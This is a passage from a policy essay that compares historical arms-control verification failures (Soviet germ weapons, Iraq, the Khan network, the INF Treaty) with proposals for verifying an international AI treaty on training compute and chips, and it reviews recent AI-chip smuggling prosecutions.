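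Bollfrass also found that agencies were more often wrong about countries that produced nuclear energy. The two findings are compatible because a large civilian program may attract attention yet make it hard to judge how far secret work has gone. Iraq before 1991 fits neither argument well. It had reactors under inspection, and outsiders badly underestimated its weapons program.

### Seeing and acting

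The lags combine time when governments did not know enough with time when they knew and waited. In the Soviet case, governments did not know enough for nearly all of the 14.6 years, and the waiting came afterward. President George H. W. Bush met Mikhail Gorbachev at Malta on December 2 and 3, 1989, about five weeks after Pasechnik's defection, and did not raise the germ program, according to the National Security Archive. The United States and Britain made their first joint protest in 1990. Internal documents described in History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show Soviet leaders debating the cover-up while they rebuffed Western complaints. By Yeltsin's account, the program continued until March 1992, more than two years after Pasechnik defected.

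Several governments knew a great deal about Khan's network early on. For at least three of the sixteen years, American and British officials knew roughly what he was doing in Libya but disagreed about when to stop him. Better monitoring would have exposed the Soviet program sooner, but it would have done little to shorten those three years.

Iraq's nuclear program was the quickest to end once inspectors had the evidence, because the Security Council had already ordered Iraq to disarm and was prepared to threaten force. The response to the biological evidence was weaker. Tucker writes that UNSCOM's investigation persuaded the Council to keep the sanctions despite French and Russian pressure to lift them. But the Washington Institute points out that the May 1995 extension added no punishment, since the Council had renewed the sanctions at every review since 1990. The only consequence for Iraq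 of four years of lying was that it did not get the relief it had hoped for.

Seeing a violation clearly doesn't guarantee a quick remedy either. The United States complained about the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1983, but Gorbachev didn't agree to dismantle it until September 1989. Podvig and Woolf attribute his decision partly to American warnings that the Senate would be unlikely to approve START, the long-range missile treaty then under negotiation, while the radar stood. Gorbachev wanted that treaty, which gave the United States leverage.

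Governments may also decide that a violation is not worth a dispute. START allowed a new type of missile only if it differed substantially from existing ones. In 2007 Russia tested an existing missile with several warheads instead of one and declared it a new type. Podvig and Woolf think this could have counted as a militarily significant violation, because it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads it otherwise could not have. The United States never raised it as a violation. Instead, the treaty's joint commission agreed that Russia would attach a red-painted box to the new missile's container so that inspectors could tell the two missiles apart. Podvig and Woolf present this as a sensible compromise, though a stricter reader could call it a violation that both sides agreed to overlook.

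### A treaty with strong verification

By contrast, verification of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty worked well for its original purpose. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The treaty took effect in June 1988, and both sides had destroyed the missiles by 1991. Inspectors could visit storage, repair and destruction sites, and each country kept a permanent watch outside one of the other's missile factories.

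Conditions were much more favorable than in the three failed cases. Both governments owned the missiles and knew where they were. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) adds that the treaty banned the whole class, so keeping or improving such missiles would have required flight tests at forbidden ranges, which the other side could detect. Inspectors went only to declared sites, and satellites and other intelligence had to find any undeclared ones. Even so, the American negotiator Paul Nitze promised the Senate only "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not secretly deploy a meaningful force.

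The inspections ended in May 2001, ten years after the last missiles were gone. In 2013 the United States privately complained that Russia had developed a new cruise missile that broke the treaty, and in 2014 it made the charge public. Russia denied it. The treaty's commission did not meet formally on the matter until late 2016, and the United States did not name the missile until late 2017. It withdrew in 2019, and the treaty ended that August.

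More inspections might not have caught the missile sooner, even though twelve years passed between the last inspection and the first complaint. The treaty's inspections covered the missiles of the 1980s and had no procedure for measuring the range of a new one. The treaty also allowed Russia to test sea-launched missiles to long ranges from a fixed launcher on land. The dispute was over whether a missile tested this way was the same as one Russia later put on trucks. Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring was adequate.

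The treaty failed at the response stage. In the Krasnoyarsk dispute, both governments accepted the basic facts about the radar and argued over what they meant. In this dispute, the United States shared its evidence with some NATO allies but never gave Russia or the public its proof that the two missiles were identical. Podvig and Woolf think this secrecy made a settlement harder. They also doubt that Russia was firmly committed to the treaty, and by 2017 the American administration was skeptical of it too.

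### What quiet years prove

If a government suspects another of cheating and ten years pass without proof, its suspicion should fall. It should fall further if the monitoring was more likely to expose a real cheater.

Let *p* be the chance of cheating that the government assumed at the start, *q* the chance of exposing a real cheater in any one year, and *n* the number of quiet years. A cheater stays hidden for *n* years with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If there are no false alarms, an innocent country produces a quiet record every time. O'Neill's formula for updating a suspicion then gives the remaining chance of cheating as

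*p*(1 − *q*)ⁿ / (*p*(1 − *q*)ⁿ + 1 − *p*).

A cheater with a 10 per cent chance of exposure each year would go undetected for ten years with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If the initial suspicion of cheating was 30 per cent, the probability of undetected cheating is 0.3 × 0.35, or about 0.105, and the probability of compliance is 0.7. Ten years without exposure would therefore lower the suspicion from 30 per cent to 0.105 / (0.105 + 0.7), or about 13 per cent.

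If the yearly chance of exposure is only 5 per cent, the suspicion falls from 30 per cent to about 20 per cent. If the yearly chance is 30 per cent, the suspicion falls to about 1 per cent. If monitoring has no chance of exposing the cheating, the suspicion stays at 30 per cent. Inspectors who visited only Iraq's declared reactors were roughly in this last position.

The evidence is weaker still because a government rarely knows *q*. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that its monitoring catches 20 per cent of cheaters each year and an even chance that the cheating is of a kind its monitoring can never see. The average is still 10 per cent in the first year. But after ten years without a detection, the suspicion is about 19 per cent instead of 13, and it will never fall below about 18. Only a different kind of monitoring could lower it further. An American analyst in the 1980s who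 relied on satellite photographs to judge Soviet biology was in this position.

The lags give rough values for *q*, the yearly chance of exposure. If *q* is constant, the average wait is 1/*q* years, so a lag of 14.6 years corresponds to about 7 per cent a year, 16 years to about 6 per cent and 4.2 years to about 24 per cent. These figures are very uncertain because each comes from a single case. Even with a 10 per cent yearly chance of exposure, about one cheater in five would go undetected for as long as the Soviet Union did. The chance was probably not constant either, since Iraq got better at hiding things as it learned how the inspectors worked.

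### What the sample leaves out

The three cases are well known because verification failed in them, so they can show how verification fails but not how often. Hansen (2011), in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*, names Iraq, Libya and the Khan network among the discoveries that had surprised observers. Any list of surprises will make intelligence agencies look bad, because it leaves out the discoveries that were expected.

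Bollfrass, who counted successes as well as failures, found that American and British estimates of foreign nuclear programs were right well over 90 per cent of the time. That rate may overstate their skill, because an agency could score well just by saying, correctly, that most countries were not building a bomb. He also found that since the 1960s, underestimates of a country's progress had been ten times as common as overestimates, which makes the false alarm over Iraq in 2002 highly unusual.

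The sample also omits cheating that nobody has discovered. If cheaters had a 10 per cent chance of being exposed each year, about 35 per cent would still be hidden after ten years. Some programs have escaped notice for a time. The United States learned of Syria's secret reactor from Israel, which destroyed it in 2007, and did not know about a North Korean enrichment plant until North Korea showed it to a visiting American professor, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon study finds agencies ill-equipped to detect emerging nuclear nations*.

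Baker gives two reasons to think that few successful nuclear programs remain secret. A government that wants its bomb to deter enemies or win prestige has to let others know about it, and a new leader may reveal what an old one hid. The first reason does not apply to Soviet germ weapons, whose value lay partly in surprise. Undiscovered cheating is therefore probably a bigger problem with biological weapons than with nuclear ones.

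These omissions distort the typical lag in opposite directions, and nobody can say which effect is larger. Leaving out cheaters who are still hidden makes the lag look too short, because they have lasted longest. It also looks too long, because the cases are famous failures and a violation that monitors catch within months rarely becomes famous.

The comparison also leaves out treaties that worked. Baker reviewed the record of three kinds of nuclear agreement: bans on acquiring nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet or Russian forces, and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest verification system in wide use had no known major failure. Seven countries pursued nuclear weapons while in the NPT, and none acquired them while still a member. North Korea announced its withdrawal several years before it had a bomb.

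Baker also writes that no country has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under full safeguards. Iraq's crash program is at least a near exception, because Iraq had ordered the use of inspected reactor fuel before the bombing stopped the program. A clean record is also only modest evidence that the system works when few countries have tested it. The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA added to find undeclared sites, has been tested against hardly any known weapons programs.

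A broader count suggests that the germ-weapons ban was not unusual in lacking inspectors. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) examined 128 arms-control agreements signed between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. Governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The count covers what the agreements required, so it cannot show whether members cheated more on those without verification.

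### Early signs

There were signs that each assumption was wrong before the decisive evidence arrived. These signs are easier to recognize in hindsight, and innocent countries can produce some of them too.

In the Soviet case, an early sign of weak monitoring was a dispute that the available evidence could not settle. After the Sverdlovsk outbreak, the CIA asked Matthew Meselson to review its intelligence. According to the National Security Archive, he doubted its sources, which were mostly second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. His team did not visit the city until thirteen years after the outbreak. When a dispute lasts that long because nobody can get in to investigate, that is good evidence that monitoring is too weak, even if the accused country turns out to be innocent.

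Before 1991, the signs of cheating in Iraq were purchases that did not match its declarations and inspections that covered only part of the Tuwaitha site. After the war, changes in Iraq's declarations were another sign. In April 1991 Iraq denied having any biological program, but on August 2 it told the first biological inspectors that it had done research "for defensive military purposes". Because Iraq had to correct a supposedly complete declaration within four months, it might have left out more.

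The response was clearly weak by 1992. That year, according to the UN chronology, the president of the Security Council issued eight formal statements about Iraq's conduct and one to the press, and Iraq went on obstructing the inspectors. In January 1993 it refused to let UNSCOM use its own aircraft. Two more statements had no effect. On January 19 France, Britain and the United States bombed sites in southern Iraq, and Iraq told UNSCOM that its flights could resume. Iraq had learned to tell the Council's warnings from real threats, so the number of warnings was a poor measure of the Council's resolve.

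Khan's orders exceeded what Pakistan needed, his staff published details that other countries kept secret, and by 2000 his laboratory was handing out sales brochures. But foreign purchases may have been less revealing than they seemed. Bollfrass found that intelligence agencies usually judged programs that relied on imports less accurately than other programs. He had expected them to be easier to track, since each purchase involves an outsider who might talk.

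## State cheating on an AI treaty: where the comparison holds and where it fails

No treaty limits the development of advanced AI, so states have none to break. As of December 2026, the United States and China, the two leading countries in the field, have agreed mainly to talk. In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping decided to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

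The two presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19, but officials hold the dialogue separately. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had led a first session in September and that the next would be on November 27. Whether the second session took place is unconfirmed.

After Shenzhen, Bessent said both presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's foreign ministry spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. Neither government has published rules or a way to check them, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. Even a detailed promise would be hard to verify, because outsiders can't see whether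 an officer considered a decision or just pressed a button.

Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI without describing them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The day before, he had told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

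The incident channel could help in a crisis by letting a government say quickly that a break-in by its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, was not a deliberate attack. But the other side could not test that claim, any more than American diplomats could test Soviet assurances about germ weapons. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government could show that such a break-in was not deliberate. The same article quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, who considers an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

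### What the treaty proposals take from arms control

Researchers have nevertheless worked out how governments might verify such a treaty, borrowing heavily from nuclear arms control. In an early example, Baker's 2023 review of nuclear agreements, he concluded that, with preparation, verifying limits on AI built with thousands of specialized chips need not be harder than problems nuclear inspectors had already managed. Governments would need ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and they would need to set up a partial inspection system early so that they could expand it quickly once they had the political will.

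The three cases support his second point. After 1991 the IAEA could extend its safeguards because it already had inspectors and agreements with most countries. The members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to build an inspection system from nothing and failed.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on large-scale compute, the processing power of thousands of AI chips running for months. It says inspectors would have to check that declared uses of compute were what the owner claimed, and look for undeclared uses at both known and hidden data centers. Iraq did secret nuclear work at both known and hidden sites, next to inspected buildings at Tuwaitha and at the disguised plant at Tarmiya.

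They propose six largely independent layers of verification, most of which have some precedent in the earlier cases:

| Layer | Nearest precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | Tamper-proof IAEA cameras | Unsolved technical problems; suppliers may not be trusted |
| Devices that intercept data passing between chips | None close | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
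| Sensors that measure power use and similar signs | Material balances | Methods are unfinished and need separate, trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programs | Pasechnik's defection | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | UNSCOM's repeated interviews | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Satellites and informants | Hard for other countries to check |

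Baker and colleagues think each layer could verify compliance by itself once fully developed. But they say a cheater could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. Governments could set up the whistleblower programs and interviews much sooner.

They also suggest that a treaty could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Iraq shows the advantage and the danger of that rule. Its obstruction was a good sign of hidden weapons programs in 1991, but by 2002 Iraq had almost nothing left to hide, and governments still took its behavior as evidence of guilt.

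The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, has drafted a much stricter treaty. Its researchers want nobody to create superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until someone knows how to make it safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide halt led by the United States and China.

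Their draft limits training runs, the long calculations that produce an AI model. It bans any run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as many operations as the ban allows. Nobody could keep more than 16 high-end chips together outside a monitored site, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips at those sites. To find chips already sold, governments would combine sales records, electricity data, intelligence, informants and challenge inspections.

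### One rule and three kinds of cheating

A milder treaty rule might require governments to declare every training run above 10²⁴ operations before it starts. If one chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for a high-end chip of 2023, the smallest run covered by the rule would take about 23,000 chip-days. A thousand chips would finish it in just over three weeks, but 16 chips would need about four years, which is why a limit on unmonitored chips could be effective.

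A government that secretly carried out such a run would resemble the earlier cheaters in some respects:

| | Soviet germ program | Iraq | Undeclared training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Size and visibility** | 40 to 50 facilities, many resembling civilian ones | Large plants, some with power lines or purposes disguised | A data center with heavy electricity use |
| **Civilian cover** | Drugs and microbial protein | Transformers, animal feed and vaccines | Ordinary computing and permitted AI work |
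| **Insiders** | Tens of thousands of staff, few of whom knew the whole | More than 150 senior staff in the germ program | Possibly a small team |
| **Secrets exposed by inspection** | Military research and industrial methods | The movements and communications of Saddam's guards | Models, code and customers' data |
| **Evidence left afterward** | Autopsy notes, test chambers and witnesses | Buried engines, traces of uranium and suppliers' records | Chips, electricity records and computer logs |

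A large chip cluster is easier to find than a biological laboratory. Its chips are expensive, few companies can make them, and a big training run needs thousands of them at once, plus the power and cooling to run them. A germ culture can grow from a tiny sample in equipment that a brewery might buy. Donald Mahley objected that there were too many laboratories for the biological protocol to cover. Far fewer data centers could carry out the largest training runs, so inspectors would have a better chance of covering them all.

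It is harder to see what the chips are doing. The same cluster can train a new model or run an existing one for customers, and the building looks the same in a satellite image either way. A permitted training run can also look like a forbidden one from outside. Iraq had to put up walls to turn its vaccine plant at Al Dawrah into a weapons plant, whereas the operators of a data center could change its work by loading different software. They could do the civilian work they had declared for eleven months of the year and carry out a forbidden training run in the twelfth.

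AI is close to biotechnology on Vaynman and Volpe's two tests. Its permitted and forbidden uses are hard to tell apart, and inspecting a data center could reveal much about the rest of the economy. Chips are easier to control than what people do with them, so most proposals begin with chips.

#### A material balance for chips

Inspectors could compare the work a data center could do with the work its owner declared. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting, and it resembles UNSCOM's calculation of how much growth medium Iraq's hospitals could have used. Independent figures would again be the most valuable, and they might come from chip manufacturers and from power meters that inspectors installed.

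At a large data center, as at a large plutonium plant, a small percentage error in the accounts can be big enough to hide a violation. A data center with 100,000 of the chips assumed above could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in 30 days. If inspectors could account for 99 per cent of that, the missing 1 per cent would be 1.3 × 10²⁴, which is more than the threshold. Faulty chips, interrupted jobs and imprecise meters could easily explain a gap of that size, so inspectors could not use the balance alone to tell a violation from ordinary waste.

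Baker and colleagues therefore combine the totals with a check on the work itself. Trusted computers would repeat selected parts of a declared calculation to see whether the results match those declared. Inspectors would still need precise measurements to catch cheating hidden in the rest.

Evidence of a secret training run might also survive less well than Sverdlovsk's autopsy notes or Iraq's buried missile engines. A run leaves mostly computer records, which the owner could alter or delete. Chips that kept secure logs of their own activity would help only if inspectors trusted the chips.

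### Why compute is a poor substitute for uranium

A nuclear weapon needs a certain amount of enriched uranium or plutonium, and better design cannot remove that need. Compute is less closely tied to what an AI treaty would be meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, so they chose a low limit.

Improved algorithms and data also let developers get more capability from the same amount of compute. Suppose the compute needed for a particular ability halves every year. After five years, the three-week run that once needed a thousand chips would need about 31, and most of the signs that had made it visible would be gone.

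Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually they would face something like Mahley's problem of too many laboratories. A compute threshold is easier to check than the Biological Weapons Convention's test of purpose, but it needs constant revision.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that improves frontier AI or makes the treaty harder to verify. This addresses the problem of algorithms directly, but a few people with ordinary computers can develop an algorithm. The drafters of the Biological Weapons Convention left research out in 1971. An AI treaty that covered research would have to rely mainly on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, and could lead to false accusations against scientists doing harmless work.

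#### Copies

Inspectors in Iraq could destroy centrifuges and missiles, and Libya gave up its equipment after the BBC China was caught. But a finished AI model is a set of numbers, called weights, that anyone with access can copy. A government caught after an illegal training run could delete its model in front of inspectors and keep another copy. No inspector could prove that the last copy was gone. The same was true of the centrifuge designs that Khan's partners put on CDs.

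A copied model still needs chips to run. Serving millions of users or running thousands of AI agents takes a lot of compute, so monitors could limit some uses even if they had missed the training. They would be much less likely to notice a few copies doing military or scientific work. Catching a training run before it finishes is therefore much more useful than catching it afterward.

### A 14.6-year lag and a one-year race

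The Soviet Union expected to keep its germ weapons for decades, and Iraq decided in 1988 to build a bomb and planned to take about three years. An AI cheater might benefit much sooner. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A secret project might gain a lead of that size in a few months.

If the Soviet lag of 14.6 years were typical, a cheater who needed only one year would face about a 7 per cent chance of exposure, and one who needed six months would face a chance of between 3 and 4 per cent. By the earlier deterrence formula, a 7 per cent chance of being caught deters a cheater only if the penalty is more than 13 times the gain. Few penalties that one nuclear power could impose on another would be that large.

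This calculation is a warning about short deadlines but should not be used as a forecast. It treats one famous failure, under a treaty that had no inspectors, as the average. The lag for Iraq's germ weapons, with inspectors in the country, gave a rate more than three times as high. An AI treaty of the kind Scher and colleagues propose would start with continuous access to known chips. The signs of a large training run also appear all at once, because the run uses its chips and electricity from the first day, whereas a Soviet standby plant could sit idle for years.

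Other differences could make exposure less likely. Biopreparat's staff had fifteen years to change their minds, fall out with their superiors or travel abroad. A team working on a single training run might need to keep quiet for only a few months. There would also be less time for a revealing accident like the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, which nearly exposed the Soviet program. Nobody has experience from which to estimate the net effect of these differences.

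Responding to a violation also takes time, as the long dispute over Russia's cruise missile showed. If a state benefited from violating an AI treaty within a year, the usual exchange of questions and denials could still be under way by then.

How much this matters depends on whether a short lead is decisive. Scher and colleagues fear that AI systems able to do AI research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one within months or a few years. If so, the other side would need to detect cheating almost immediately. If progress stayed gradual, the other side could restart its own program and catch up, so a detection lag of a year or two would be tolerable. American governments similarly tolerated some delay in finding changes to Soviet missiles.

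### The case for several checks

Supporters of AI verification answer that no single check has to work quickly if several work at once. Suppose each of the six layers had only a 7 per cent chance of exposing a cheater in a given year, the rate derived from the Soviet case. If the layers were fully independent, the chance that at least one would expose a cheater within a year would be 35 per cent. With a 20 per cent chance for each layer, it would be 74 per cent.

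The layers would not be fully independent, though. Whistleblowers, interviews and human spies all depend on people who know about the violation, so a government that kept its project within a small, loyal group would weaken all three at once. If those three worked as one check, the 74 per cent would fall to 59 per cent. A device attached to a known cluster also cannot monitor one that nobody has found.

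#### Chips and their suppliers

Supporters also argue that because so few companies can make advanced chips, governments could record each new chip and follow it to its buyer. This would close much of the gap that Khan exploited, since his workshops made parts from common metals that nobody was counting.

Chips already sold would be harder to account for, and the number of suppliers may grow. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the American chips it was still allowed to buy while it tried to build its own industry. He thought China was probably many years behind, The Straits Times reported. But if China succeeds, the United States will know less about how many chips China has, and a treaty would need inspectors inside Chinese chip factories. Scher and colleagues treat the possible spread of chipmaking as a reason not to wait.

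A country may also use compute outside its territory. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented data centers abroad by the end of 2027. New American restrictions in November may reduce that share. A treaty that counted only chips in China would miss this rented compute. But the foreign owners would have their own rental records, which a cheating government could not easily falsify.

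#### Insiders

Whistleblowers have the best record in the earlier cases, but their value depends heavily on how many people understand the violation. If each such person had a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 1,000 of them would have about a 63 per cent chance of being exposed that year, compared with about 5 per cent for a project with 50.

Most of the Soviet program's large staff did not know enough to expose it, so headcount can be a misleading guide to a secret program's risk of exposure. Data center technicians might know even less, since they can keep the machines running without being told what the software does.

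AI researchers may have more contact with foreign colleagues than Soviet weapons scientists did, and a treaty could give them a legal, confidential way to report violations. Baker and colleagues include protection for informants whose governments try to silence them. But the governments most likely to cheat would be the least likely to honor that protection, so an informant might still have to leave the country before reporting, as Pasechnik did.

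### When monitoring looks like spying

Critics doubt that rival governments would let these checks operate. Daley's *Proving the Negative* describes a loop that works against verification. Better monitoring gathers more information, which makes the monitored government more afraid of spying. That government then restricts access, which makes its rival more suspicious. The rival asks for better monitoring, and the fear grows again.

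UNSCOM's search of the offices of Saddam's guards had a similar effect in Iraq. The American drug industry's reaction to the Pfizer visits suggests that the fear can grow even when inspectors probably learn nothing valuable.

The loop could be stronger for AI because model weights are valuable and easy to take. An inspector who saw the layout of a drug factory might learn something about its methods, but a monitoring device that leaked a company's model weights would give away the product itself. The United States would be installing such devices in the data centers of China, its main rival, and would have to accept Chinese devices in its own.

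Baker and colleagues want to break the loop with equipment that both sides have inspected, which would analyze the data on site and report only whether the rule had been kept. If the equipment were reliable, inspectors under an AI treaty could confirm compliance without learning the secrets around it, an advantage UNSCOM never had. But each government would have to be confident that the other had not tampered with the equipment, and many of the necessary technologies do not exist yet or have never faced a determined attack. Baker and colleagues also warn that monitoring could centralize information and power if governments did not restrain it.

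Even perfect monitoring would not settle who acts on a violation. Scher and colleagues would put the treaty under an executive council whose first members were the United States and China. They reason that these two countries hold the real power over AI and would accept nothing less. But they are also the countries most able to cheat, and neither could expect the other to vote to punish itself. The Soviet Union's veto in the Security Council gave it similar protection.

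The draft allows sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, action to disrupt a dangerous project. These could deter smaller countries. If China or the United States broke the rules, the other would most likely respond by resuming its own training, which by Iklé's reasoning is too weak to deter cheating. The two governments could agree on a heavier penalty in advance, as the Security Council did when it made Iraq's oil exports depend on disarmament, but Iraq accepted those terms after losing a war.

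## Private channels in AI: smuggled chips, copied models and systems that escape control

No treaty limits AI, but the United States requires a license to export advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to China. Smugglers have allegedly sent billions of dollars' worth to China without a license. The resulting court cases are the best public record of a private channel in AI, although most of the charges have not gone to trial.

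### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds AI servers. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker.

The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use. According to the charges, the manufacturer delivered the servers, often through Taiwan, and a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. To get the orders approved inside Super Micro, the two men and the buyer's executives allegedly wrote false records naming the buyer as the end user.

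The buyer spent about $2.5 billion on servers in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department says only that "massive quantities" reached China. Its most specific figure is at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. News reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the value diverted, which the department has not said.

Prosecutors say the defendants also set out thousands of non-working replica servers where the buyer was supposedly storing the real ones. Super Micro's compliance staff saw some of the replicas during an audit in August 2025. That December, security cameras allegedly recorded Sun and another broker relabeling some of the same replicas for an inspection by the Commerce Department, which enforces the export rules.

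Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on October 8, 2026, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang had not appeared in court by October, the Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported in *假伺服器掩護真走私*. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not prove what Liaw and Chang did.

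If the account of the dummies is right, smugglers can set out fake servers for inspectors to count, just as Iraq planted missile nosecones for UNSCOM. Under any AI treaty that relies on counting chips, inspectors would therefore have to see the machines perform a calculation or have some way to identify the chips inside them.

### The Lui case

On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a small California company called Earthmade Computer. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) accuses him of using false paperwork to send restricted servers to China. According to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*, Lui and others allegedly shipped the servers first to Malaysia and Singapore, where exports needed no American license, and then to China. The charges cover 2023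 and 2024.

In January 2024 Lui bought 27 servers for about $7.6 million and shipped them from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. If each held eight chips, as such servers usually do, the order came to 216 chips. At the speed assumed earlier for a high-end chip of 2023, those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about 107 days. Scher and colleagues propose that nobody keep more than 16 such chips outside a monitored site, so this order was more than 13 times their limit.

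Hindustan Times reports in *Greg Lui DOJ charges* that an email to a Malaysian official allegedly confirmed that a buyer in China had received the 27 servers. World Journal's *涉走私逾3億元AI產品去中國* dates the email to two months after the shipment. If both details are correct, someone in the Malaysian government had reason to know about the diversion more than two years before the arrest. But Malaysia did not restrict the re-export of advanced American AI chips until July 2025, so the official may have had no rule to enforce.

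Lui pleaded not guilty on October 5, and a judge allowed his release on bail of about $1.5 million. An FBI official said Lui had sold to the Chinese government, a claim no court has tested.

### Other investigations

The American prosecutions are only part of the picture, because several Asian governments are investigating the same trade. The cases stood as follows in late November 2026:

| Case | Allegation | Status |
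|---|---|---|
| **Super Micro** | Servers sent to China through a Southeast Asian buyer | One guilty plea; one defendant denies the charges; one has not appeared |
| **Lui** | Over $300 million in servers sent through Malaysia and Singapore | Pleaded not guilty; released on bail |
| **Aperia, Singapore** | False statements to suppliers about who would use the servers | Five people and six companies charged; one executive has pleaded not guilty |
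| **Megaspeed, Singapore** | Chips possibly diverted to China | On a US trade blacklist; no charges disclosed |
| **Taiwan** | Illegal exports of newer Nvidia chips to China | Nine people indicted in September |

In the Aperia case, executive Alan Wei Zhaolun denied the charges in July (Hess 2026, *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips*). Prosecutors later charged Shi Bingzhe, who held senior posts at two companies that had bought 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions (Tom's Hardware, *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*). *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Tom's Hardware) reports the Taiwanese indictments.

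### What the smugglers share with Khan's network

Khan's partners sent centrifuge parts through Dubai under false end-user certificates. The alleged chip smugglers used Malaysia and Singapore in much the same way, with front companies posing as the final customers. A transit country suits this trade when selling to it is legal and its officials do not check where the goods go next.

Money is the obvious motive in both trades. Earthmade allegedly received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months of 2024. Daniel Geiges, the engineer who helped supervise Khan's South African order, had thought about reporting it and worried about his pension. The messages quoted in the Super Micro indictment suggest a similar unease. Fortune (2026) reports that when an executive sent Liaw an article about accused chip smugglers and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally," Liaw tried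 to reassure him. When a broker sent Liaw news of more arrests in August 2025, he allegedly replied with sobbing emojis and continued the trade.

If those messages mean what prosecutors say, other people's arrests did not deter him. Export conspiracy carries up to 20 years in prison, far more than Khan's partners served. But the sums involved were very large, and by Iklé's reasoning a long sentence deters little if the smuggler thinks he is unlikely to be caught.

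#### What the supplier could have noticed

The Southeast Asian buyer accounted for one in every 20 dollars that Super Micro earned in 2024 and 2025, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026). Purchases on that scale can be checked against electricity use, much as UNSCOM checked Iraq's imports of growth medium against what its hospitals used. A server with eight high-end chips draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so a thousand of them need about 10 megawatts, plus cooling. If the buyer was running its servers, it should have had a data center and an electricity bill consistent with that load. Storing them would have meant leaving expensive machines unused while they lost value.

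A company may have innocent reasons for storing servers, such as a data center that opens late. Super Micro did carry out an audit, but the dummies allegedly deceived its staff. The company said in August 2026 that an independent review had found its current senior managers knew nothing of the scheme. *Super Micro Board Sued Over Alleged China Diversions* (Lotshaw, 2026) reports that a shareholder has since sued the company's directors and officers, accusing them of enabling it. Neither the review nor the lawsuit settles whether anyone besides those accused of the scheme ignored the warning signs.

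Better-trained staff might have helped Super Micro more than they would have helped Khan's Malaysian factory, where even nuclear experts could not be sure what the parts were for. Everyone in the Super Micro case knew what the goods were, and the alleged lie was about their destination, which a supplier can check by visiting it and comparing records. But according to the indictment, one of the people deceiving the compliance staff was a member of the company's board.

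### Why chips are harder to control than centrifuges

Few honest businesses need a gas centrifuge, so an order for thousands of them is suspicious almost anywhere. But thousands of universities, banks and cloud companies have good reason to buy AI servers, so investigators have to pick out the illegal orders from a huge legal trade in identical goods.

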